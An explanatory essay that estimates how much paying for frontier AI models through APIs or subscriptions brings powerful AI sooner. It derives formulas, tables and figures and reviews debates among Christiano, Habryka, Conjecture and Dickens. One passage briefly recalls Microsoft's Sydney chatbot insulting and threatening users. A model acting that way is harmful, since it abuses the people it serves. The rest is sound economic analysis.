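# How much spending on frontier AI models through their APIs speeds up AI progress

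## The steps from an API bill to time saved, and the arithmetic

Most companies that put artificial intelligence into a product use a model that another company trained. Their software sends text to the model through an application programming interface (API), the model returns an answer, and they pay for each use. Only a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable models, and these are called frontier developers. An application is a product built on another company's model, such as a tool that drafts contracts or answers a shop's customers.

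Frontier developers spend heavily on building the next model, and part of that money comes from their customers. An application that pays for API access may therefore help stronger AI systems arrive slightly sooner. People who think society needs time to prepare for such systems see this as a drawback of building on frontier models. The size of the effect matters to them, since a speedup of a few minutes would hardly affect their decision, but a few weeks might. Estimating it requires tracing the money through several steps, at each of which some can go to other uses, and then converting the amount that reaches research into time saved.

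### What the bill pays for

AI developers charge by the token, a small chunk of text that is often a word or part of one. To calculate a bill, OpenAI's help pages say, the company counts the tokens the customer sends, those it has already processed and stored (cached input) and those the model produces, then multiplies each count by its own rate and adds the results. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, one of its strongest models, lists rates of $8 per million input tokens, $0.20 per million cached input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

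Suppose an application sends 5,000 tokens, a document of several pages, and gets 1,000 back. The input and output cost 4 cents each, or 8 cents in total. If the developer already holds 4,000 of the input tokens in its cache, the price falls to just under 5 cents. At 8 cents a request, $10 million a year pays for 125 million requests, or about 340,000 a day.

The developer produces those answers by running the trained model on specialised chips. This is called serving, or inference. Research compute is the chip time used for experiments and for training new models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's chips and spending, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use for either purpose. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so more research compute mostly means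 a larger rental bill.

The split between research and serving customers differs from company to company. According to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Anthropic used a larger share for research. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year and an estimate that less than a third of it went to serving customers.

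Research compute also covers more than the final training runs of released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that those runs made up about 10 percent of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The figures were 12 percent for Z.ai and 23 percent for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest of the money went to experiments at various scales, model-generated training data, and models that the companies never released. An extra dollar of research compute is therefore more likely to buy more experiments than a longer final run.

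### Where the money can drop out

If an application has an API bill of B dollars, frontier developers would have received some of that money even if the application did not exist. Without the contract-drafting tool, for example, some of its users would have paid for a chatbot subscription and pasted their contracts into the chatbot, or used a rival tool that runs on the same model. The net-new share, n, is the fraction of the bill that frontier developers would not otherwise have received. It refers to the developers as a group, so an application that switches from OpenAI to Anthropic adds no net-new money by switching.

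Next, the developer pays for the computing needed to answer the requests. Customers can buy Anthropic's models directly or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and these resellers may take a cut. The margin after serving, m, is the fraction of the customer's payment left after the serving cost and any reseller's cut.

The developer can use the leftover money to hire staff, advertise, cut prices or rent more chips for research, or it can keep the cash. Pass-through, p, is the fraction of an extra leftover dollar that the developer adds to its research compute budget. A developer short of cash might add nearly all of it, while one that can borrow as much as it wants might add nothing, because it would have rented the same chips anyway. Developers can plan to spend far more than their income. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*, Anthropic announced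 in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

Chip response, c, is the fraction of an added compute budget that buys additional chip time. The rest goes to higher prices. When chip factories and power suppliers cannot deliver more this year, developers who offer more money mostly raise the price of renting chips. They may still get some more chip time, because frontier developers share the world's chips with many other users and can outbid them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Chip time that one frontier developer wins from another does not increase the group's total.

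Multiplying the bill by the four fractions gives the extra research dollars, x:

x = B × n × m × p × c

Because the fractions multiply, middling values shrink the result quickly. Four factors of one half leave a sixteenth of the bill.

All four are marginal quantities. A marginal figure describes what happens to the next dollar when everything else stays the same, whereas company accounts mostly give averages over all dollars, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a developer with $10 billion of revenue spends $6 billion on research compute, under contracts it signed last year. The average is 60 cents per dollar of revenue, but a new customer who brings in $10 million doesn't change those contracts, so the marginal figure for this year is zero. The marginal figure can also be higher than the average. If a developer spends only $2 billion of its $10 billion on research compute but has decided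 to put every further dollar there, the average is 20 cents and the marginal figure is a full dollar.

Serving costs show a similar but smaller gap. The margin is 85 percent on serving overall and nearly 90 percent on added revenue, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese-language account of how the research firm SemiAnalysis reads Anthropic's share prospectus.

### From research dollars to an earlier date

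Time saved means how much earlier developers reach a given level of AI capability because of API spending. It can be calculated on the simple assumption that developers reach that level once their cumulative research spending hits a fixed total. The calculation doesn't require knowing the total or how steeply capability rises with spending. It works even if each improvement costs ten times as much as the one before, because it depends only on the date when cumulative research spending reaches the total.

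Now add x dollars to the running total at some point before that date. Developers need x dollars less from their ordinary budgets to get to the line. If they are spending R dollars a year on research by then, the last x dollars would have taken them x/R years to spend, and they can now skip that stretch. So for a one-off sum

years saved = x / R

where R is annual research spending at the date when developers reach the level. The formula treats R as constant over the stretch that they skip, which is harmless when the stretch lasts hours or days.

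Suppose an application spends $10 million through an API, all four factors equal 1, and research compute costs $50 billion a year when the level arrives. The $50 billion is a round number, about what Epoch AI reports OpenAI alone has committed to spend on compute in 2026, including compute for serving. The time saved is $10 million divided by $50 billion a year, which is 0.0002 years, or about 1 hour 45 minutes. Research at that rate costs $137 million a day, so the $10 million covers about 7 percent of one day.

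For that research budget, the result is an upper bound unless some factor exceeds 1, since any factor below 1 lowers it. With every factor at one half, the same bill saves between six and seven minutes. The main factor to check is pass-through, which could exceed 1 if a developer used a dollar of revenue to raise more than a dollar from investors.

Choosing R also means deciding whose spending counts. If ideas spread quickly, the frontier developers' research is roughly a common pool, and R should cover all of them. Denain and Wu describe ideas spreading through publications and rumours, through training on the output of a rival's model, and through learning that something is possible. If each developer instead kept its ideas secret, R should include only the leader's budget. A payment to the leader would then save more time than the pooled figure suggests, and a payment to any other developer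 would save none. Both formulas here treat the research as a pool.

A dollar saves less time when the level is further off, because research budgets are growing. By the time developers reach a distant level, R is larger, so a fixed sum pays for a smaller fraction of a day's work. The table starts from the illustration's $50 billion and keeps all factors at 1.

| Developers reach the level | Time saved by $10 million if research spending doubles each year | Time saved if it quadruples each year |
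|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| In 1 year | 53 minutes | 26 minutes |
| In 2 years | 26 minutes | 7 minutes |
| In 3 years | 13 minutes | under 2 minutes |

One payment therefore moves different parts of later progress forward by different amounts. It might make next year's models arrive an hour sooner, but models three years from now only a few minutes sooner.

Dollars stand in for what developers accumulate, which is closer to effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A new method that gets the same result from half the chip time doubles effective compute. Since chips and algorithms both improve, a research dollar buys more effective compute in 2028 than in 2026. The derivation works the same way in these units, dividing extra effective compute by annual effective compute. An early dollar is then worth less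 than x/R in dollars implies, unless the experiments it paid for helped find the better algorithms.

### When the spending grows with the industry

A one-off sum is a poor model for a customer whose bill keeps rising, or for API customers taken together. Suppose instead that a constant share s of all research spending exists each year because of such customers. The result also depends on how fast research spending grows. Let g be the natural logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies in a year, so g is 0.69 if spending doubles, 1.10 if it triples and 1.39 if it quadruples. Recent growth has been near the upper end of that range. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* finds yearly growth of about fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, though these figures cover serving as well as research.

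When spending grows at a steady rate g, all the money that developers have spent up to a given date comes to R/g, where R is the annual rate on that date. With yearly doubling, for instance, the whole history of spending equals 1.44 years at the final rate. The customers' part of it is s × R/g. Put that in place of x in the first formula, divide by R, and R cancels:

years saved = s / g

The formula is the sum of many one-off cases, as a year-by-year count shows. Suppose s is 1 percent and spending doubles every year. In the last year before developers reach the level, their annual rate of spending rises from half of R to R, and they spend 0.72 × R in total. One percent of that is 0.0072 × R, which by the first formula saves 0.0072 years, or 2.6 days. Spending was half as much the year before, so that year contributes 1.3 days. Earlier years contribute 0.7 days, 0.3 days and so on, halving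 each time, which brings the total to 5.3 days. Dividing 0.01 by 0.69 gives the same answer, 0.0144 years.

The estimate s/g is slightly too low when the share s is large. Without these customers, developers would have had only the fraction 1 − s of the money, and would have had to wait −ln(1 − s)/g years for growth to make up the shortfall. This exact figure is about 12 percent higher than s/g when the share is 20 percent, but the difference is negligible at 1 percent.

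When spending grows more slowly, a given share saves more time, because developers would need longer to make up for its absence. A 1% share saves 2.6 days if spending quadruples every year, and 20 days if it grows by 20% a year.

Half of the time saved in the doubling case comes from the final year, and in the quadrupling case three quarters does. The total therefore depends little on whether an application existed five years ago, but a lot on whether its spending keeps pace with research budgets to the end. A customer whose bill stays flat while research budgets quadruple loses three quarters of its share every year, so s/g would badly overstate its effect. For such a customer, one should apply the first formula to each year's bill and add the results.

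Few published estimates convert money into time, but an informal one in the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) also distinguishes a lasting rise in spending from a one-year rise. The post is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. In a discussion of how much ChatGPT's release had sped up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work, one commenter guessed that a 2 to 5 percent rise in total AI investment might bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year.

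These guesses fit the formulas fairly well. If 2 percent corresponds to one week and 5 percent to two, s/g implies that investment was growing by a factor of 2.8 to 3.7 a year. For the single-year case, the first formula gives two to six days if spending triples every year and AGI arrives a year after the extra money. The agreement may be partly luck, because the participant gave no formula and was talking about all AI investment, which the other side in the exchange put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023.

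That other participant also guessed that a dollar put into AI applications speeds up AGI about a tenth as much as a dollar of direct AGI research, and admitted that the number was close to random. This single figure combines most of the factors that n, m, p and c are meant to separate.

The one-to-two-week guess depended on how fast investment was growing, how much of that growth would have happened anyway, how sharply returns diminish, and how much human capital matters. The formulas account for growth through R and g, and for what would have happened anyway through the net-new share and pass-through. They leave out human capital, so if developers have more chips than their researchers can use well, an extra dollar of compute saves less time than x/R.

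## The view that the effect is small and proportional to spending

On the simplest view, a payment speeds up AI progress in proportion to its share of total research funding. Almost every customer's share is tiny, so their effect is tiny too. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI in 2017 to work on RLHF and left at the start of 2021, defended a version of this view in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He guessed that a 2 to 5 percent rise in investment might bring AGI forward by one to two weeks.

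*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* appeared on January 25, 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Christiano's figures describe the industry as he saw it then. He and his critics were arguing about a product's release, but the same reasoning applies to API spending.

### From $10 billion to one or two weeks

The main critic in the comments argued that ChatGPT's release should count as about $10 billion of added investment in AI capabilities research across the industry, much of it inside Google. The critic reasoned that the release had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had raised OpenAI's valuation.

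To defend the figure, the critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. The critic then supposed that investment varied by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on how well AI products did. ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 percent of that amount to have contributed $10 billion, which the critic thought was reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

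Every number in this chain was a guess, and another commenter thought the total was much too high. The commenter calculated that $50 billion each would let the large technology companies hire and equip about 55,000 people apiece, when their entire workforces were only 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the total was about $50 billion for the major companies combined.

Christiano at first called the $10 billion unreasonable. He doubted that ChatGPT had raised even OpenAI's valuation by that much, since a large part of that valuation came from other products, including the coding model Codex and the upcoming GPT-4. He was willing to accept the figure once he saw that the critic was defining AI investment broadly enough to total $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion a rise of 2 to 5 percent. He then gave three estimates of time saved, which can be partly checked with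 the formulas s/g and x/R.

| Change | Christiano's guess in 2023 | What the formulas give if spending triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| Investment is 2 to 5 percent higher from then on | 1 to 2 weeks | 7 to 17 days |
| Investment is 2 to 5 percent higher for one year | Less than a week | 2 to 6 days if AGI arrives a year later, 6 to 16 hours if it arrives three years later |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, counting all effects | 1 to 4 weeks | The same as a lasting rise of 2 to 8 percent |

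His guess for the lasting rise requires spending to roughly triple each year (a g of about 1.0 to 1.3). Total AI investment, as the critic broadly defines it, could hardly have kept growing that fast, since it would have gone from $200 billion to more than $5 trillion in three years. But the computing budgets of frontier developers have grown about that fast, and they matter more for the arrival of AGI. His guess therefore makes sense if the added $10 billion raised frontier research by the same 2 to 5 percent as everything else. If research spending had grown by only 50 percent a year, the same rise would have saved 18 to 45 days.

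The one-year figure is smaller because the extra $10 billion comes only once, while research budgets keep growing. If those budgets triple every year, Christiano's "less than a week" holds for the whole range as long as AGI was at least eleven months away.

His range for the release as a whole is wider because he thought ChatGPT had also sped up AI in other ways. He suggested that drawing more people into the field might matter more than the money, and said he hadn't thought much about the number. The critic, who expected more of the added money to go directly towards AGI, guessed 8 to 16 weeks.

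If a lasting $10 billion a year brings AGI one to two weeks closer, as Christiano guesses, then an application that spends $10 million a year, growing in step with the industry, brings it closer by a thousandth of that, or 10 to 20 minutes. This assumes that each dollar of the API bill does as much for AGI as the average dollar of AI investment in 2023. Dividing the $10 million by a $50 billion research budget instead gives over an hour and a half, but only if the whole bill reaches research.

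### Whether the effects can add up

Part of Christiano's case against the $10 billion was that the critic's way of assigning credit would produce too many large effects. He listed other influences on AI investment, such as the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the surprising success of transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) and the release of GPT-3. The list also included applications built on language models, which were already earning hundreds of millions of dollars. He argued that all the causes together have to explain 100 percent of the variation in investment, "not 100000%", even though it is easy to tell a story in which any one of them moved tens of billions of dollars.

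API customers can apply the same check to themselves. If a thousand companies each believed their product was responsible for 1 percent of AI investment, their claims would add up to ten times the actual investment.

Christiano later corrected this argument in his critic's favour, and the critic admitted to having made the same mistake. Independent causes partly cancel, because some raise investment in a given year while others lower it, so their variances add up rather than their effects. Suppose that investment typically ends up $100 billion above or below what people expected. If the effects added up, ten causes worth $10 billion each would account for this. Because variance depends on the square of each effect, it takes a hundred such causes (100 × 10² = 100²). ChatGPT could therefore have been worth $10 billion without being a very unusual event.

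The correction matters less for the money that customers pay through an API. Those payments all affect research in the same direction, and customer money can't make up more than 100 percent of research budgets. If an application pays for 0.02 percent of research, its effect can exceed that share only if its payments also change what other people spend, for example by attracting investors.

Christiano applied the same kind of proportional reasoning to people. When a commenter argued that progress on AI capabilities is easier than progress on safety, he replied that this doesn't change the number of days by which safety researchers speed up AI, because that number depends on how much they contribute relative to capabilities researchers, and easier progress raises both groups' contributions.

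He also made such an estimate for himself in a footnote he later added to the essay. He wildly guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two guesses agree, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. They also pass his test for adding up. He placed himself among the 100 people who had sped up AI the most, though not in the top ten, and 100 people with 0.3 percent each would account for 30 percent of progress. Unlike the formula x/R, this method doesn't shrink old contributions as budgets grow. A few days gained in 2018 still count as a few days in 2023, unless someone else would have made the same advance soon afterwards.

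### Money that would have come anyway

That condition leads to Christiano's other main argument, about what would have happened without ChatGPT. He thought that investment mostly follows fundamentals, such as how capable the models are, and that his critic gave too much weight to chance. Language models had become much better than most people realised, and ChatGPT made this obvious. He thought people would have noticed without it, probably by the time OpenAI released GPT-4, which it did that March.

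He therefore wanted to know how much spending the release had brought forward, and by how long. Suppose that ChatGPT set off an extra $10 billion of investment a year, and that GPT-4 would have set off the same increase four months later. The release then added only four months of the extra money, or about $3.3 billion. If the $10 billion were instead a one-off sum that investors would have spent a little later anyway, but still before AGI, total spending by that date wouldn't change and x/R would give no time saved. Some effect might remain if the early money paid for experiments that made later research more productive.

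This objection lowers an application's net-new share. If a company spends $10 million a year on a frontier model for five years, it spends $50 million in total. But if a rival would have launched a similar product six months later, won the same customers and paid the same API bills, the company has added only six months of spending. That is $5 million, so its net-new share is 10 percent. An application with many close competitors would add even less, while most of the spending could be net new for an application that finds a use nobody else would have tried for years.

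The critic doubted that ChatGPT was so easy to replace, because long after GPT-3, Anthropic was the only other lab focused on capabilities that had built its own RLHF system, and some of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano answered that models had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that the team behind ChatGPT would have used RLHF or something equally good without his work. The critic didn't accept this as independent evidence, because the team's leader, John Schulman, was partly motivated by safety.

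A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. The critic believed, based on another commenter's guesses, that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the best available alternative to RLHF. If so, the alternative had produced a chatbot that a company could hardly sell, and RLHF had been worth a lot of money. Another participant thought that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly and that good training data would have given much better results without RLHF. The case is therefore weak evidence about how long the industry would have needed to produce a successful chatbot without RLHF.

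Christiano also argued that the effect is likely to be small because lower spending now leaves room for faster growth later, once people realise what the models can do. The formula s/g leaves out this catching up, because it assumes that spending grows at the same rate with or without the customers. If spending does catch up, the formula overstates the time saved.

### Judgements about a $20 subscription

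People who ask whether their own payments matter are usually thinking of a $20 monthly chatbot subscription. Many have decided that the effect is too small to worry about, but few have explained why.

In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, Ladish (2023) planned to spend $480 on ChatGPT over two years and to give the same amount to two nonprofits that work on AI risk. He thought $20 a month made only a small difference to a company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training. He had no principled reason for donating an equal amount.

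The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda replied that the subscription's impact would be negligible, because each user's share is ChatGPT's total impact divided by several million. If five million subscribers together caused the full four weeks of acceleration at the top of Christiano's range for ChatGPT's release, each would have brought AGI forward by about half a second. The formula x/R gives a similar answer of 0.3 seconds, if all $480 went to research and research cost $50 billion a year.

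Another commenter objected that even a tiny contribution could matter a great deal, since an AI catastrophe would be so bad. adekcz (2024), in *Cancelling GPT subscription*, used much the same argument to urge people to stop paying OpenAI. Nanda accepted the commenter's argument in principle but compared the subscription with the other things a person could do about AI risk. Ladish's job was to reduce that risk, and Nanda thought that his work did vastly more good than his subscription did harm. If a catastrophe would be ten times worse, both the good and the harm are ten times larger, so their ratio stays the same.

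The objector also said refusing to pay could influence others. Nanda doubted that one person's example would persuade more than about five people, and thought a mass boycott was unlikely to decide whether such products made money.

Nanda's comparison explains why someone who works on AI safety needn't worry about $20 a month, but it doesn't show that a large customer's effect is negligible. A company that spends $10 million a year on API calls for an application pays as much as about 42,000 subscribers, and it may do nothing to reduce AI risk.

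In a much-discussed 2024 comment on the forum LessWrong, Zach Stein-Perlman said that people could make up for $20 paid to OpenAI by giving less than $1 to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks. He assumed that OpenAI kept the whole $20 because serving the subscriber cost it nothing. He gave no argument for the figure, describing it as a strongly held belief that was "not justified here". He was responding to Bayesian Investor's *Boycott OpenAI* (2024), in which a blogger who had cancelled a subscription conceded that a boycott was unlikely to get enough attention to influence the company. The blogger hoped instead to discourage good researchers from working there, and thought that OpenAI could lose its lead if it lost a few of them.

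Stein-Perlman's figure compares the harm that $20 does at OpenAI with the good that $1 does at the charity. It could be correct because the payment hardly speeds up AI, or because donations to AI safety are very effective, so it doesn't imply any particular amount of time saved. Assuming that a 1 percent rise in safety spending cancels out a 1 percent rise in spending on AI capabilities can give a similar figure. If the world spends 100 times as much on capabilities as on safety, a donation of 20 cents then offsets $20. But no one has shown that equal percentages cancel out. Dickens (2025), in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription*, built an explicit model and got a median of 6 cents in donations per dollar spent, close to Stein-Perlman's figure, but a mean of 87 cents.

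Other comments called the effect small without estimating it. In the discussion *What would stop you from paying for an LLM*, one participant said that the effect of paying on the speed of AI "seems minor compared to other things". A ChatGPT user who replied to adekcz called the effect of a single subscription very modest and thought the gain in productivity was worth more. These comments show that people who worried about AI risk often still felt comfortable paying for AI, but they are not independent evidence that the effect is small.

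The participants in *Boycott OpenAI* also considered whether a customer could give OpenAI less money while still using its models. One recommended replacing a subscription with the API, because a typical person's chats cost far less that way. If the effect is proportional to spending, switching reduces the effect by the same fraction as the bill. Another had heard that OpenAI sometimes lost money on the requests it served, which would mean some customers left it with less cash for research. A third replied that OpenAI wouldn't serve requests at a loss unless it gained something else from them, in which case the cash it receives understates what those customers are worth to it.

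## The view that revenue counts for more than its cash value

A payment can do more for research than its share of the budget suggests if it also leads other people to spend. Oliver Habryka, who argued with Christiano about ChatGPT, thought its release had led others to spend by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. Others have since argued that ordinary customers have a similar effect because their payments make a developer more attractive to investors. If they are right, a dollar of revenue could increase research spending by more than a dollar.

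### Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks

Christiano guessed one to two weeks for a lasting $10 billion rise in investment, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka's estimate was much higher partly because he expected a good part of the money to go directly towards AGI, where he guessed each dollar would speed up AGI three to five times as much as other money in AI. He also saw a small chance that the release had made a huge difference to the race, and he thought the new investment would attract further investment.

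He didn't show his arithmetic, but the guesses are roughly consistent. Multiplying one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks, so the race and the follow-on investment have to add another five or six. A small chance of a large effect could account for that. For example, a 5 percent chance that the release brought AGI two years closer adds about five weeks on average.

The race could also have had the opposite effect. Habryka worried that governments would find AI harder to regulate once Google and Microsoft had both committed to it. Another commenter replied that large companies sometimes favour rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and that sudden breakthroughs might increase public support for regulation.

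The race has little to do with API spending. A participant in a related discussion pointed out that OpenAI already offered a version of GPT-3.5 that followed instructions through its API before ChatGPT came out, but it hadn't taken off in the same way. The participant credited ChatGPT's success to its simple chat window. One more company paying for a well-known model probably won't start a race the way a product that surprises the whole industry may.

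Habryka was also the commenter who guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications does a tenth as much for AGI as a dollar spent on direct research, which lowers the estimate for API customers. This discount is compatible with his multiplier of three to five. If all of the $10 billion went to AGI research, and such research made up 11 to 26 percent of all AI investment with applications making up the rest, each dollar would do three to five times as much for AGI as the average AI dollar.

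For an application that spends $10 million a year, the discount removes most of the difference between his estimate and Christiano's. A thousandth of 8 to 16 weeks is 80 to 160 minutes, and the discount cuts that to a tenth, or 8 to 16 minutes. Scaling Christiano's estimate to the same spending gave 10 to 20 minutes.

The discount might be too large, because an application company spends only part of its money on the API. Suppose it spends a quarter of its funding there and the rest on salaries and marketing that do nothing for AGI. If each dollar of funding is worth 10 cents of direct research on average, each API dollar must be worth 40 cents. The $10 million would then save 32 to 64 minutes, which is still less than if it all went to research.

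### Whether early progress compounds

A few weeks after Christiano's essay, the AI safety company Conjecture published a reply, *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argues that taking small steps slightly earlier can have large effects later, because progress grows exponentially until a line of research runs out.

On an exponential curve, however, an early boost saves a fixed amount of time. If capability doubles every year, raising it by 1 percent today means it reaches every later level 5.2 days earlier, whether that level is one year away or ten. The absolute gap between the boosted and original curves still widens, because the boosted curve stays 1 percent higher.

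Even so, a constant gain is larger than the formula x/R gives for a distant level, because the formula leaves out any effect of one extra payment on later research budgets. If better models bring in more revenue, and that revenue pays for more research, later budgets rise too. In the extreme case, where budgets grow in exact proportion to all the research done so far, the payment brings distant levels forward by as much time as near ones. With research costing $50 billion a year now, $10 million would then bring a level three years away 1 hour 45 minutes closer. If spending doubles every year, the formula gives 13 minutes, so compounding would multiply the effect by eight. If spending quadruples every year, compounding would multiply it by 64.

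This may be the best argument for a large multiplier, but it works only if budgets respond fully to past progress. If budgets depend on how many chips suppliers can deliver, or on plans that investors have already financed, an extra payment barely changes them and x/R is a more accurate estimate.

Conjecture also disputed Christiano's point that others would soon have done the same work anyway. It argued that markets are efficient only under heavy competition, and that few frontier researchers faced much commercial pressure before ChatGPT. Conjecture separately argued that getting more out of existing models also speeds up AI, citing chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step. The technique took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon, which suggests that useful ideas can go neglected for a while.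 If the same is true of products, an application that finds a new use for a model may have a high net-new share.

### From a subscription to investors' money

Dickens built the most explicit model of how revenue attracts capital. It covers a chatbot subscription, but the same steps apply to API spending. A dollar of revenue raises the developer's valuation, which lets the developer raise and spend more capital. The model then divides this extra spending by what all frontier developers spend in a year.

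For the first step, Dickens thought the effect could be very small, because investors may care about what AI will earn years from now and hardly look at current revenue. He thought it could also be large, because investors had valued Anthropic at 36 times its revenue in its most recent funding round. He looked briefly for evidence on how funding rises with revenue, found nothing useful, and settled on a median of 7, the multiple for a typical startup in 2025. For the second step, he assumed that a developer raises 5 to 20 percent of its valuation.

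A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year. Multiplying by 7 gives $1,680 of added valuation. In the model's central case, the developer raises 10 percent of this, or $168, which is 70 cents of new capital per dollar of revenue. The range of 5 to 20 percent gives $84 to $336. These amounts don't include the subscriber's $240, which would be additional.

Dickens expected the industry to spend $66 billion in 2026. Dividing $168 by $66 billion a year gives 0.08 seconds. The $66 billion covers all spending, including staff and serving, so the calculation assumes that developers spend the same share of the new capital on research as they do of their other money.

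He based the $66 billion on what three developers raised in 2025: $40 billion for OpenAI, $13 billion for Anthropic and perhaps $10 billion for xAI. He assumed that the money would last 18 months and that the three made up half the industry. Those assumptions give $84 billion, not $66 billion, and the higher figure would lower the result to 0.06 seconds.

Actual spending in 2026 has been higher than either figure. Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), a collection of press reports on the company's share prospectus, gives first-half revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, so operating costs were about $17 billion. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss, so costs in that quarter alone were higher than in the whole first half. If the fourth quarter costs at least as much, Anthropic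 will spend more than $51 billion in 2026. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in the same year. Together the two companies are spending at least $100 billion, and if they make up half the industry, the total is $200 billion.

The amount of capital raised per dollar of revenue has changed too. Anthropic raised $65 billion this year, 6.7 percent of its $965 billion valuation. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, published days later, reports that the company expected annualised revenue of more than $50 billion by the end of July. At $50 billion, the round raised $1.30 per dollar of annual revenue. Doubling first-half revenue instead gives $32.6 billion a year, or about $2 raised per dollar of revenue.

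The table applies these figures to the subscription and to an application that spends $10 million a year. It assumes that all the revenue is net new, and that developers both spend the new capital and reach the level this year.

| Inputs | New capital per dollar of revenue | Industry spending per year | Time saved by $240 | Time saved by $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickens's model with a 10 percent raise | $0.70 | $66 billion | 0.08 seconds | 56 minutes |
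| The same ratio with 2026 spending by Anthropic and OpenAI | $0.70 | $100 billion | 0.05 seconds | 37 minutes |
| The same ratio if the two make up half the industry | $0.70 | $200 billion | 0.03 seconds | 18 minutes |
| Anthropic's 2026 round, spending by the two companies | $1.30 to $2.00 | $100 billion | 0.10 to 0.15 seconds | 68 to 105 minutes |
| Anthropic's 2026 round, the two make up half the industry | $1.30 to $2.00 | $200 billion | 0.05 to 0.08 seconds | 34 to 53 minutes |

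Higher spending has roughly offset the larger amount of capital per dollar. Even the highest estimate for the $10 million customer is under two hours. This is about what x/R gives if the whole bill goes to research and research costs $50 billion a year.

### Why the average is so far above the median

The final step of Dickens's model is unrelated to speed and estimates how much a subscriber should donate to AI safety to make up for the harm. He multiplied the subscriber's share of industry spending by the total cost of offsetting the harm that AI companies do. He assumed that the AI safety community spends $30 million to $100 million a year and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough, which gives a total of $300 million to $10 billion. He called this total the hardest number to estimate, and acknowledged that the model assumes money alone can buy safety.

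The published results, a median of 6 cents and a mean of 87 cents per dollar spent, include this step, so they aren't estimates of how much research a dollar pays for. If the offset cost were ten times higher, the recommended donation would be too, but the subscription would still save 0.08 seconds.

The mean is so much higher than the median because a few extreme cases raise it a lot but barely affect the median. For example, if the right donation were 6 cents in 95 cases out of 100 and $16 in the other five, the median would be 6 cents and the mean 86 cents.

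The ranges in the post suggest that the revenue multiple is the most likely source of the extreme cases. Dickens wrote the model in Squiggle, a language for calculating with uncertain quantities. Squiggle normally treats a range as covering 90 percent of a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. On that basis, the ranges for the raise, safety spending and the 10-to-100-fold increase would together make the mean only about one and a half times the median, but the published mean is more than 14 times the median. Of the inputs Dickens discussed as uncertain, only the revenue multiple has no stated range, and his arguments about it run from "hardly at all" to "a lot".

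For the multiple alone to explain the rest of the gap, its high end would have to be about a thousand times its low end. With a median of 7, its mean would then be close to 70, about twice Anthropic's multiple of 36. It is uncertain whether the multiple is responsible, because the post's central values give a donation of about 2 cents, not 6, so the model must have used somewhat different inputs. If the multiple is responsible, the average time saved also rises, to nearly a second for the subscription and about ten hours for the $10 million customer. Those averages would depend on multiples well above those that investors have paid for Anthropic. At $965 billion, the company was worth 19 to 30 times its revenue, depending on the revenue figure used.

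### What a customer proves to investors

A commenter on adekcz's appeal to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions made a simpler version of the argument. Training costs so much that AI companies risk never earning it back, and investors would lose interest if everybody used the free version of ChatGPT. The commenter therefore suggested that each subscriber, besides paying $20, raises OpenAI's real and perceived ability to make money by 1/N, where N is the number of subscribers.

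The result depends on how much investment one credits to the subscribers. Suppose OpenAI had 10 million subscribers in 2025 and would have raised none of that year's $40 billion without them. Each would then account for $4,000 of investment, about 17 times the price of a year's subscription. But OpenAI also sold API access, and investors were paying for its technology and prospects too, so subscribers account for only part of the sum.

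For API customers, the natural equivalent is a share of revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so a customer spending $10 million a year provides 0.015 percent of it. The same share of the $65 billion funding round is $9.6 million. Even if investors cared only about current revenue, the customer would therefore bring in slightly less investment than it paid Anthropic.

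Later customers also provide less new evidence of demand than early ones. The first million subscribers showed that people would pay for a chatbot, and the next million mostly confirmed it. A customer matters more than its share of revenue if it shows that a whole new industry will pay for AI, but few applications do that.

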